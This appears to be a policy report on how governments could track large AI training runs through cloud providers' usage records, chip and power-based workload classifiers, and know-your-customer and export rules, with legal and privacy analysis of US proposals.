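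Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court has applied this doctrine to bank records and dialed phone numbers. Lu concludes that it probably also covers cloud customers' compute usage, but not encrypted content, which Lu compares to the contents of a locked briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is closer to writing in code or in a foreign language, neither of which creates a right to privacy. Lu replies that the Court has since become much more protective of digital data.

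The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which came after Lu's article, supports that reply. Police investigating a robbery had obtained from Google the location histories of phones near the scene. The Court ruled 6–3 that this was a search, even though Google held the data. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that the majority compared location histories to emails and documents that a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers. A developer's code and training data fit that description fairly well.

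The Court's reasoning about location records applies much less well to a bill for chip-hours. The Court left its older decisions on bank and telephone records standing, and an invoice for 70.2 million chip-hours is far more like a bank record than a record of someone's movements. In dissent, Justice Alito warned that the majority's reasoning might one day protect a person's Amazon purchases, which are closer to a cloud bill, though he thought the third-party doctrine covered them. WilmerHale expects courts to give more protection to records that reveal more about someone's personal activities, and a company's chip rentals reveal very little about those.

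Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has looked at. If a provider's software flagged a suspected training run, an official could probably read the chip-hours without difficulty, but might well need a warrant to open the customer's training data and confirm the suspicion.

Lu's second argument concerns the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people or companies say things. The government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the burden isn't excessive. A report of chip-hours easily meets this test, but an assessment of what a model might do may not. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that providers report certain foreign customers' training runs if the resulting models could help with malicious cyber activity. Lu objects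 that a provider would have to give an opinion about a model it may be unable to inspect. This objection is strong, and it would be a good practical reason to reject such a rule even if the courts upheld the rule.

Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech, since code can express ideas and the encryption reflects the provider's public stand on privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI demanded software to unlock a dead gunman's phone, but the FBI got in another way and the court never settled the question. This part of Lu's case is weaker because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and many companies advertise what their products do as a matter of principle. If such advertising were enough to make code expressive, a company could avoid a security rule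 by campaigning against it.

Lu largely accepts that regulators can manage with usage records, recommending that governments limit themselves to objective measures of compute and predicting that courts would uphold such a rule. Lu therefore disagrees with Heim and colleagues much less than the talk of backdoors suggests. But Lu warns that the information that is easiest to collect may not be the best indicator of danger.

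Usage records are enough for a regulator to identify the few customers it should question. They can't establish what a model is for or what it can do, but the regulator can ask the developer, and can seek a warrant if it has good reason to doubt the answers. Neither step requires general access to customers' files. A dishonest developer could still lie about a model's purpose with little fear that the provider's records would expose the lie, though lying about size would be much riskier.

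### Trade secrets and customer trust

Disclosing usage records can harm a developer even when collecting them is lawful. A rival that learns a developer has just doubled its cluster can guess that a larger model is coming, and perhaps when. The risk is greatest when the provider also develops models, as Google does, because it holds such information about its own competitors. A government that collected the records from every provider would create one more place from which they could leak.

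Leaving detailed records with the provider, as Heim and colleagues prefer, would reduce that risk. They suggest that governments could receive anonymous totals for general policy, and that providers could report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These limits are sensible, but anonymity would be hard to preserve at the frontier. If only two or three companies rent clusters of 30,000 chips, anyone who follows the industry could probably work out which company caused a sudden jump in the total.

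A duty to identify only very large customers should have little effect on ordinary people, because nearly all of those customers are companies. European data-protection law, for example, protects individuals much more strictly than it protects corporations. Extending the duty to every customer would be far more intrusive and would add little information about frontier training.

Foreign customers have additional reasons for distrust. Heim and colleagues cite US surveillance orders that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022, and a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. European courts have twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect privacy well enough. If US providers had to report their customers to the US government, a foreign developer might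 rent from a company elsewhere, and the government would learn less than before. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government.

Regulators need to trust the provider, because it can alter the billing records it produces, while a customer hardly can. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with close financial ties both profit from rapid progress in AI, which gives them unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They propose outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection in such cases. Their examples of close ties are Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, so the problem affects some of the runs that a regulator would most want to check.

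## Recognising training from chip and power measurements

A bill for 70.2 million chip-hours doesn't show whether the chips trained a model or answered chatbot queries. Workload classification is an attempt to infer from measurements whether chips are training a model, running a finished one (called inference), or doing other work such as a weather simulation. Most earlier research had tested it on users who weren't disguising their work. Three studies from June, September and October 2026 also tested it against people trying to disguise their training. They measured inside the chip, on its power cable, and at a whole site's electricity supply, and an inspector has to trust different people depending on where the measurements are taken.

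### How training differs from other work

Inference needs only a forward pass through the model. Training adds a backward pass to work out how the parameters should change, so it takes roughly three times the computation and energy for the same number of tokens.

An outside observer doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed, so high power use alone is weak evidence of training. Inference can also load a chip much as training does, especially while the model processes users' prompts (prefill). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, the June study, examined how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. Of 286 set-ups that involved no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to use changes in the measurements over time.

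A chip's power draw dips briefly at the end of each training step, when the chip adjusts the model's parameters. This optimiser update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, leaving the arithmetic units largely idle. Inference has no such update, so the dip helps distinguish training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update was the most recognisable part of training.

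The power draw of a large training run also rises and falls in a regular cycle of roughly a second. All the chips must finish a step and exchange results before they can go on, so they draw a lot of power while computing and about 30% less while exchanging. An inference service receives requests at irregular times and keeps regrouping them, so its power draw usually has no steady cycle. The pattern is strongest when many chips work in step. Kimpson and colleagues measured a swing of only a few watts on a single A100.

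### Chip readings collected by the provider

The June study used nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. The readings contain none of the customer's code or data. Collecting them once a second does not noticeably slow the customer's work, whereas a more detailed profiling tool can make a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They used these recordings to build a random forest, which combines the outputs of many simple decision trees, and tested it on runs they had kept back. Given 30 seconds of readings, it was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled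 3.06% of other work as training. It also worked well on undisguised jobs when tested on a chip model that had been left out of its examples.

The classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average against new kinds of disguise. The average fell to 92.2% when the researchers included evaders who had studied how the classifier worked, and the hardest disguise reduced detection to 43%. Once the classifier was given examples of a disguise, it detected every case. A provider would therefore have to keep updating its classifier, and would benefit from keeping the details secret.

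A provider can use this method without trusting the customer if it controls the software that collects the readings, which it normally does except in bare-metal rentals. A regulator that relies on the results has to trust the provider. To check the provider itself, or a developer with its own data centre, the regulator would need chips whose readings the owner cannot falsify. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that the tamper-resistant systems this requires don't exist yet.

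The largest test used eight chips in one machine, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Training on several chips was easier to detect than training on one because the traffic between chips gave the classifier more information, and it caught at least 99.6% of the disguised multi-chip cases. This is encouraging for larger clusters, but the study did not test training across more than one machine, and a frontier cluster joins thousands of machines over a network.

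### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem of falsified readings by clamping their own current probe around the power cable of an H200, a successor to the H100. The probe took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and of 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in the data used to build it. In a separate test, that data included recordings of each model doing other work, and the classifier correctly identified 94–100% of genuine training.

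A regulator might not need such an expensive instrument. When the researchers cut the data to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still about 95%.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth. A further check aimed at the optimiser update raised that last figure to at least 98%. In the models for which they give figures, the disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so a 90-day run would take about 125 to 290 days on the same chips, and the developer would have to pay for the extra time.

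With this method, the inspector doesn't have to trust the customer or the provider about what the chip is doing. But the inspector needs access to the building, and the probe has to be secure against tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the authority would probably need to monitor the site continuously. They tested one chip, and if every chip needed its own probe, the 90-day run in the earlier example would require 32,500 probes.

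It is also doubtful whether a classifier built in one laboratory will work elsewhere. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from an H200. One labelled every sample of prefill as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4% of samples, but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The test was not like for like, because the new recordings came from a much smaller model and a somewhat different measuring set-up, but a regulator would constantly face such differences.

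Kimpson's own method checks whether a chip is doing anything other than what its operator has declared. The inspector first records the chip's current during the declared work, and software then raises an alarm when the current departs from that pattern. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training. It also detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

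The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about 29 minutes of that time, which is far too little to tell how often a busy inference service would set off alarms. The monitor also depends on its initial recordings. With a recording from a single day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, and a faulty recording could make it miss real training. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recordings and to test the monitor regularly with known training.

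This approach would suit a site that serves a few known models, but it is a poor fit for a public cloud, where customers run whatever they like and nobody could record all of it in advance.

### A meter for a whole site

The October study by Kimpson and colleagues moves the measurement to the data centre's electricity supply, where one meter could cover thousands of chips. Their software looks for the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run and tracks changes in its speed. Real runs often change speed because one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run. In simulations, a simpler method that searched for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted substantially.

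When nobody was trying to hide the training, the new method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detection fell to about a third when the simulated meter averaged power over a full second, so an ordinary electricity meter may be too slow for this method.

The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples. But a run lasts for weeks, and the researchers still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way by combining the samples over a whole day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a test on a very small language model, disguises of this kind also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for frontier models, which nobody has tested, a developer would need between 1.9 × 10^26 and 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP to do the work of an ordinary 10^26 FLOP run. A developer that rented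 its chips would have a much larger cloud bill, which would make the run more conspicuous in the provider's records.

The inspector again doesn't have to trust the customer or the provider, as long as neither can tamper with the meter. The study comes closest to the size of a frontier site, but only in simulation, because measurements from real sites are proprietary. The 96% is therefore a prediction of what a real meter would detect. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements, but they devised the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real power data.

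Other activity can also produce meter readings that look like training. The researchers simulated a chip's power-management cycle, a repetitive non-AI program, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Classifiers using the same kind of power data labelled each of these as training in at least 97% of cases. If several customers share a site, a single meter at the entrance cannot show which one is doing the training.

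A power meter also cannot reliably show how large a run is. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that the energy needed for one operation on an A100 varied by a factor of about 25, depending mainly on the number format. A dishonest operator could hide computation equal to at least 41% of the machine's full capacity while keeping the power reading plausible. For the cluster in the earlier example, which could perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, the hidden computation would be about 10^26 FLOP, enough for a run at the threshold of the revoked executive order.

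With the strictest additional checks, which included rerunning the declared work, Kimpson and colleagues could lower the upper limit on hidden computation to 5.9% of capacity, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the example. These figures come from A100s and may differ for newer chips. Even so, a regulator applying a compute threshold will still need to know how many chips ran and for how many hours.

### Prospects for frontier clusters

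None of these studies measured more than eight real chips at once. The physical signs should persist at larger scale, and the rhythm should become stronger, so an undisguised frontier run would probably be recognisable. The exact detection and false-alarm rates are much less likely to hold at that scale. The experiments also used only Nvidia chips, whereas Google and Amazon rent out AI chips of their own design.

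Changes in how developers build models may be a more lasting problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two converge. The European Commission's definition of training compute already includes the generation of synthetic data. Physically, that work is inference, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would leave it out of the training total.

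Before these studies appeared, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that identifying a chip's work from its power use was "likely difficult" if a well-resourced state was trying to prevent it. None of the new tests involved such an opponent, so the results don't overturn that judgement. But they are fairly strong evidence that a cloud provider could recognise training by an ordinary customer, who would have less skill and more to lose from a large drop in efficiency.

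### False alarms among many customers

A false-alarm rate of 3% can make a classifier almost useless if large training runs are rare. In an invented example, a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom ten are training very large models and the other 9,990 are not training anything. The provider checks each customer once, using 30 seconds of readings and the June classifier.

The classifier would probably flag all ten large runs, but it would also flag about 306 (3.06%) of the other 9,990 customers. Only about 3% of the 316 customers flagged would be training a large model.

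The provider could improve the list by reducing the false-alarm rate or checking fewer customers. The table rounds the number of customers and assumes that the classifier detects 98.9% of large runs in every case.

| Customers checked | False-alarm rate | Large runs flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 3.06% | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| All 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
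| The 50 largest | 3.06% | 10 | 1 | 89% |

A provider could lower the false-alarm rate by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a customer, but it would then miss more training. It could also combine readings over a longer period, as the October study did. Combining readings works well if the errors are mostly random, but if a customer's normal work resembles training, the classifier may make the same mistake every day. If the provider checked every half-minute and treated each result separately, it would make 2,880 checks a day. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, an average customer who was not training anything would set off 88 false alarms daily.

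It is better to start with the largest customers. The provider's billing records already show which customers have enough chips for a very large run, and the rest do not need to be checked. The advantage is larger in practice than the table suggests, because many small customers also train models. A classifier would correctly flag them, but a regulator looking for frontier runs does not need their names.

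Even a correct alarm is only a reason to ask questions. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't show that anyone has broken an agreement. The customer may have made a mistake in its declaration or had a good reason to change its plans.

### Use by providers and regulators

None of these studies describes a cloud provider or regulator using such a classifier to look for undeclared training, and all of them treat practical use as something for the future. A provider could be using one internally without having announced it. The closest practical example in the June study is earlier research on power use across part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. That research was done for energy planning, but it found consistent differences between training and inference.

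The method from June would be the easiest of the three for a provider to adopt because it needs no new equipment. But each provider could classify only the work on its own chips, and a regulator would have to trust the provider's results. Probes and site meters could provide independent evidence, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that installing probes would require its own regulation.

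## Know-your-customer duties for cloud providers

A provider that recognises a large training run may still not know who is behind it, because a customer can open an account under a false name or on somebody else's behalf. Banks have the same problem, and most proposals for identity checks on cloud customers borrow from banking law. Two were drafted as detailed legal texts in the United States, but California's governor vetoed one and the other was still a proposal in March 2025.

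### The banking model

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) starts from US banking law, which requires banks to identify their customers and the beneficial owners, the people who own or control a company. Banks must also check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit.

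These duties achieved little until the government enforced them. From 1972 to 1985 regulators mostly ignored failures to report large transactions, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split their money across days or accounts to stay below that limit, a practice known as structuring. Others hid behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper.

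### Egan and Heim's proposal

In 2023, US cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, so a Chinese company could use chips remotely that it could not legally import. Egan and Heim wanted to close that gap and also to let the US government know which domestic companies were building the most capable models, so their scheme would cover both American and foreign customers. It would also guard against an AI system renting chips for itself, since every large customer would have to be a real legal entity.

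The checks would apply only above a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. Outsiders know GPT-4's training compute only very roughly, so a regulator would have to choose a number.

The provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into operations and keep a running total, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and a customer ran the 32,500 H100s of the earlier example at 40% utilisation, the warnings would come on days 45 and 72, and the customer would reach the threshold on day 90. A provider that knew only the chip-hours and assumed peak speed would calculate day 36 instead, so a law would have to specify which calculation to use.

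The running total also includes experiments. Egan and Heim note that a developer's whole project may use two to four times the compute of the final run. They did not expect this to matter much, because they thought nearly all customers would be far below or well above the threshold. Customers ordering thousands of chips also usually negotiate with the provider's sales staff, which gives the provider time to do the checks before the run starts.

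The provider would ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner. It would check these against government registries and ask in general terms what the customer wanted the chips for. It would then watch for use that didn't fit that purpose, such as usage typical of training by a customer that had said it would only run finished models.

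Under Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, cloud providers would tell the government only about customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs include a listing under US sanctions or export controls, strong links to a country of concern, and unclear funding. A well-known American developer would normally not match the profile, so the record of its training run would stay with the provider. The main exception would be a request for far more compute than current frontier models use, which is also a warning sign. The scheme would therefore be better at alerting officials to a sudden jump in scale than at giving them a complete list of large runs.

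### The Commerce Department's draft rule

In January 2024 BIS published a draft regulation, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would require cloud providers to check the identity of nearly all their foreign customers and, separately, to report some of those customers' training runs.

The checks had no compute threshold because their original targets were hackers, who can do serious damage from a small account and then quickly open another. They would apply to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which the draft defined broadly enough to include free trials, bare-metal machines and services that look up domain names.

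Each provider would first write a Customer Identification Program, a set of procedures for identifying its customers. It would start by determining whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were "US persons", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the country. If they all were, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account.

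The provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would have to verify the customer's identity, with documents or by other means, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would also have to set out when it would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

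The same checks applied to a customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised "substantial control" over it. An American company with a foreign founder who owned 30% would have to go through the checks.

A foreign reseller, which rents capacity from a US provider and sells it on, would need its own identification programme. The US provider would have to ensure that the reseller had one and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. The provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not corrected its failures.

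Every year the provider would certify to Commerce that its programme met the rules. According to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a copy of the draft in a database of AI laws and proposals, the certification would include the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, details of foreign accounts that the provider had failed to verify, and the tools it used to detect large training runs. Commerce would thus have learned whether any provider was using classifiers of the kind researchers have since tested. The certification would not include a list of customers, and the provider would keep their records in case law enforcement asked for them.

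### Reporting a foreign customer's training run

Section 7.308 of the draft would have given the government information about individual training runs. A provider would have had to report any transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that might lead to the training of a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could have exempted a provider with good security practices from the identity programme, but not from this reporting duty.

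The report would identify the customer and its owners and describe how the customer paid. It would also give:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and completion dates
- the training practices, including the type of AI chip
- the developer's precautions against theft of the model, and any relevant security breaches in the previous four years.

The draft did not ask for the number of chips, but an official could have worked it out approximately. For a reported run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s over 90 days, the hardware formula gives

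N × U = 10^26 ÷ (7,776,000 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 13,000

At 40% utilisation that means 32,500 chips, and at 30% about 43,000. The official could then ask the provider whether it had rented that many to the customer. This would help catch a false estimate, but only if the provider had not copied the customer's figures into the report.

The provider would have to report a transaction within 15 days of it occurring, or of learning that it was reportable. A foreign reseller would report to the US provider on the same timetable, and the provider would pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Because the draft covered proposed transactions as well as completed ones, Commerce could have known about a run months before it began. The draft did not provide for publishing the reports.

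The duty to report depended on what the provider knew. Commerce took its definition of "knowledge" from export law, where it includes awareness of a high probability that something is true and can be inferred from a deliberate failure to look. In one of the draft's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The company would have to report if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train a covered model. In another example, a project starts out too small to report but grows during training, and the duty begins once it is large enough.

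A provider could easily report a customer who described its plans honestly. If the customer said nothing about its plans, the provider would have to decide whether an order for thousands of chips made a covered run highly probable, and it could not tell from the bill alone.

The draft also did not say how large a "large AI model" was. Commerce intended to publish separate technical conditions, possibly including an amount of pre-training compute, and to update them as the technology changed. This would have been easier than rewriting the regulation every year or two, but it meant providers commenting on the draft could not tell how many customers they would have to report.

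### The two executive orders behind the draft

Commerce acted under orders from two presidents. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. The White House (2021) told Congress that the order rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and on a national emergency over cyberattacks, in effect since 2015. Commerce asked for public comments that September and received 21.

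President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the requirement to report training runs and the duties concerning foreign resellers. It also created a separate reporting duty for developers. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) placed the order under the same emergency.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. A presidential notice from March 2025 records that revocation but lists the 2021 order with no sign that he had revoked it too. The identity checks therefore still had an executive order behind them, but the order that called for section 7.308 had been revoked. Trump or a later president could replace it with a new order under the same emergency powers.

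The last firm evidence of the draft's status also dates from March 2025, when AGORA listed it as proposed but not enacted. It is unclear what Commerce has done with it since, so readers can't assume its duties are in force in October 2026. A separate US export rule, set for November 2026, deals with remote access to chips.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, would have required checks on domestic customers too. According to the California Legislature's digest, anyone operating a computing cluster would have needed written policies, including an assessment of the customer, for customers who used enough compute to train a "covered model", the bill's term for the large models it regulated. The duty depended on the amount of compute, regardless of where the customer was based.

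According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version, operators would have had to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, besides identifying the customer. In the terms Heim and colleagues later used for cloud providers' roles, this would have made the operator an enforcer as well as a verifier.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 sets transparency standards for AI systems and creates a public computing cluster, according to the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025).

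| | Egan and Heim | Commerce's draft | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | American and foreign | Foreign, or with a foreign beneficial owner | American and foreign |
| What triggers the checks | Crossing a compute threshold | Opening an account of any size | Using enough compute to train a covered model |
| Provider's duty when a customer plans a large run | Check the customer and report it if it looks high-risk | Report the run to Commerce if the customer is foreign | Apply written policies, including an assessment of the customer |
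| Outcome | A recommendation | Proposed in 2024, still not enacted in March 2025 | Vetoed in 2024 |

### American customers

Under Commerce's draft, the government would have learned almost nothing about most American frontier training. If OpenAI trained a model on Microsoft's chips, Microsoft would have had to report it only if OpenAI had a foreign beneficial owner or was training the model for a foreign client. The same would have applied to Amazon or Google if Anthropic trained a model on their chips.

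The Commerce draft focuses on foreign customers because the orders behind it dealt with foreign threats. A rule for domestic customers would need another basis, such as an act of Congress. In principle, a state can also legislate, as California tried to do with SB 1047. That bill's approach is better for a government that wants to know about large runs in general, while the Commerce draft's makes more sense for export control.

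### Resellers and shell companies

Resellers put at least one more company between the provider and the person training the model. The draft rule treated American resellers as providers and covered foreign resellers through their contracts with US companies. It did not count a US provider's foreign subsidiaries as US providers, because several companies had argued that the 2021 order didn't cover such subsidiaries. A subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity might still have counted as a foreign reseller, but one that ran its own data centre abroad could have fallen outside the rule.

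The Department of Commerce could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, since only the providers knew it. The annual certifications would have given the department its first list. But if a reseller's customer resold access to the chips, the provider would be relying on a check made by that customer, two companies away.

Shell companies could exploit the definition of a beneficial owner. If five foreign investors each held 20% of an American company, all would fall below the 25% ownership threshold, and the provider would have to treat them as beneficial owners only if they had "substantial control". Commerce asked for comments on what that phrase should mean.

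The draft was also unclear about an American company that rented chips to train a model for a foreign client. Section 7.308 covered training "on behalf of" a foreign person, but another clause exempted accounts whose holder and owners were all American. One of the draft's examples suggests that the American company would itself have to report the run if it was supplying the computing as a service, though a company set up to conceal its client would be unlikely to do so.

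Some commenters in 2021 thought know-your-customer rules would fail because skilled hackers would get around identity checks, and for small accounts they may well have been right. Renting tens of thousands of chips under a false identity is much harder, and Egan and Heim point out that so few customers buy on that scale that a government team could investigate each one. Such investigations would work well against shell companies, as long as the buyer places one large order with a single provider.

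### Developers that own their data centres

Know-your-customer rules do not cover developers that train models on their own clusters. Under the Commerce draft, a developer such as Google or Meta would have had no provider to identify it or report its run, and extending the rule to Americans would not have changed that.

A developer could also fall into this gap by putting its own chips in a rented hall, where the landlord supplies space, power and cooling but no computing. In the draft's example of a rented facility, the company that runs the training for a foreign client has to report, and the owner of the building does not. If the developer is training a model for itself, no one is providing a cloud service.

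Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might have to monitor and record their internal use of computing power as if they were their own customers. They left open whether to cover companies that sell computing hardware. A seller would know who had bought 32,500 chips, but not what the buyer later did with them. Egan and Heim thought either extension would probably need a new executive order, because the 2021 order covered only cloud services.

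For a developer with its own data centre, it is simpler to place the duty on the developer itself. SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to send the state's attorney general statements of compliance and report safety incidents, wherever they trained. But an inspector could check a developer's reports against a cloud provider's records only if the developer rented computing power, which gives a secretive developer a small extra reason to build its own cluster.

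### The cost of the checks

Critics of banking rules often complain about their cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, but they expected their own scheme to cost far less because it would affect only a few customers of a few well-resourced companies. The cost of checking a customer's directors and owners is negligible compared with the tens of millions of dollars the customer spends on a training run.

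Commerce's plan would have covered many more accounts, and most commenters in 2021 expected substantial costs. In its 2024 draft, the department estimated that the plan would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud computing. Designing an identification programme would take a manager 80 hours and cost $9,440. Checking each new foreign account would then take about 20 minutes, or $39. On the highest assumptions, checking new accounts and updating the programmes would cost about $144 million a year across all 1,837 firms.

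The highest assumption is only 1,000 new foreign accounts per firm each year, which looks low for a company the size of Amazon. But even a million accounts at $39 each would cost $39 million, which the largest providers could easily absorb. Small resellers would find the fixed costs harder to bear. Commerce proposed to let American resellers adopt their supplier's programme, and it expected to give firms a year to comply.

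Few accounts are large enough to train a frontier model, so most of this expense is unnecessary for finding large runs. The broad checks are worthwhile only if they help enough against hacking.

### Privacy

The privacy objection is also stronger against the Commerce draft than against a scheme with a high threshold. Providers would have had to keep a foreign customer's payment details and a dated log of the internet addresses used to reach the account, even for one person trying out a free service. American customers would have had to supply information too, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking. Several commenters worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law.

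Commerce replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions in those laws. It also left out national identity numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary, and told providers to limit access to staff who needed the records. These safeguards would at least reduce the harm from a leak. Commerce only asked whether providers should have to delete American customers' data.

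Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only a company's identity, its chip-hours and some facts about its cluster, not the customer's code or data. They concede that the provider therefore cannot confirm what the customer says it is doing. Their list of requirements includes the home addresses of a customer's owners, which is intrusive, but a company of that size will usually have given its bank the same information.

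### Losing customers to foreign clouds

Some commenters warned that foreign customers would leave US providers. They were mainly concerned about another part of the draft, which would let Commerce restrict or ban accounts held by particular foreigners, or by anyone in a country with many foreign users involved in cyberattacks. Commerce promised to weigh the competitive damage to US providers before using this power, and to consult other departments. That may do little to reassure customers choosing a provider for a long contract.

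Egan and Heim argue that the United States could introduce know-your-customer rules alone at first because its companies dominate the market. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, most of them owned by leading American technology companies. Over time, though, they expect unilateral rules to push customers who value privacy towards less regulated countries.

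They still prefer identity checks to a ban on Chinese use of American clouds, which US lawmakers proposed in 2023. They argue that American companies would lose business under a ban and China would be encouraged to rely on its own chips, while a provider that knows its customer can cut off access whenever the risk changes. This is a fair argument against a complete ban, but it assumes that somebody notices the change in time.

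The 2023 know-your-customer proposal calls for other countries to adopt the same checks in the longer term, with an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. It suggests that the United States could, if necessary, threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused. Agreement was not close at the time. Japan saw no need for more regulation of AI, Britain was wary of burdening its industry, and the European Union was still negotiating its own AI law.

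## The November 2026 US export rule on remote access to chips

The rule that BIS brought into force on 19 November 2026 applies to companies that ship chips, whereas Commerce's 2024 draft would have made American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. A supplier needs an export licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre abroad that gives companies from China, or from certain other countries, access to a large amount of computing power. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around the limits on chip sales by using data centres in third countries.

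### The gap in the earlier controls

By the mid-2020s Chinese companies were renting advanced American chips abroad on a large scale. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there served customers in China. Since October 2023 a supplier had needed a licence to ship such chips to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS had not said whether that phrase covered renting. Its older advice suggested that renting wasn't covered, because a company that supplies computing capacity doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology.

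In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a much broader scheme, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of some advanced models' trained parameters. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also warned chip suppliers to treat a cloud provider's training of AI models for a Chinese company as a sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

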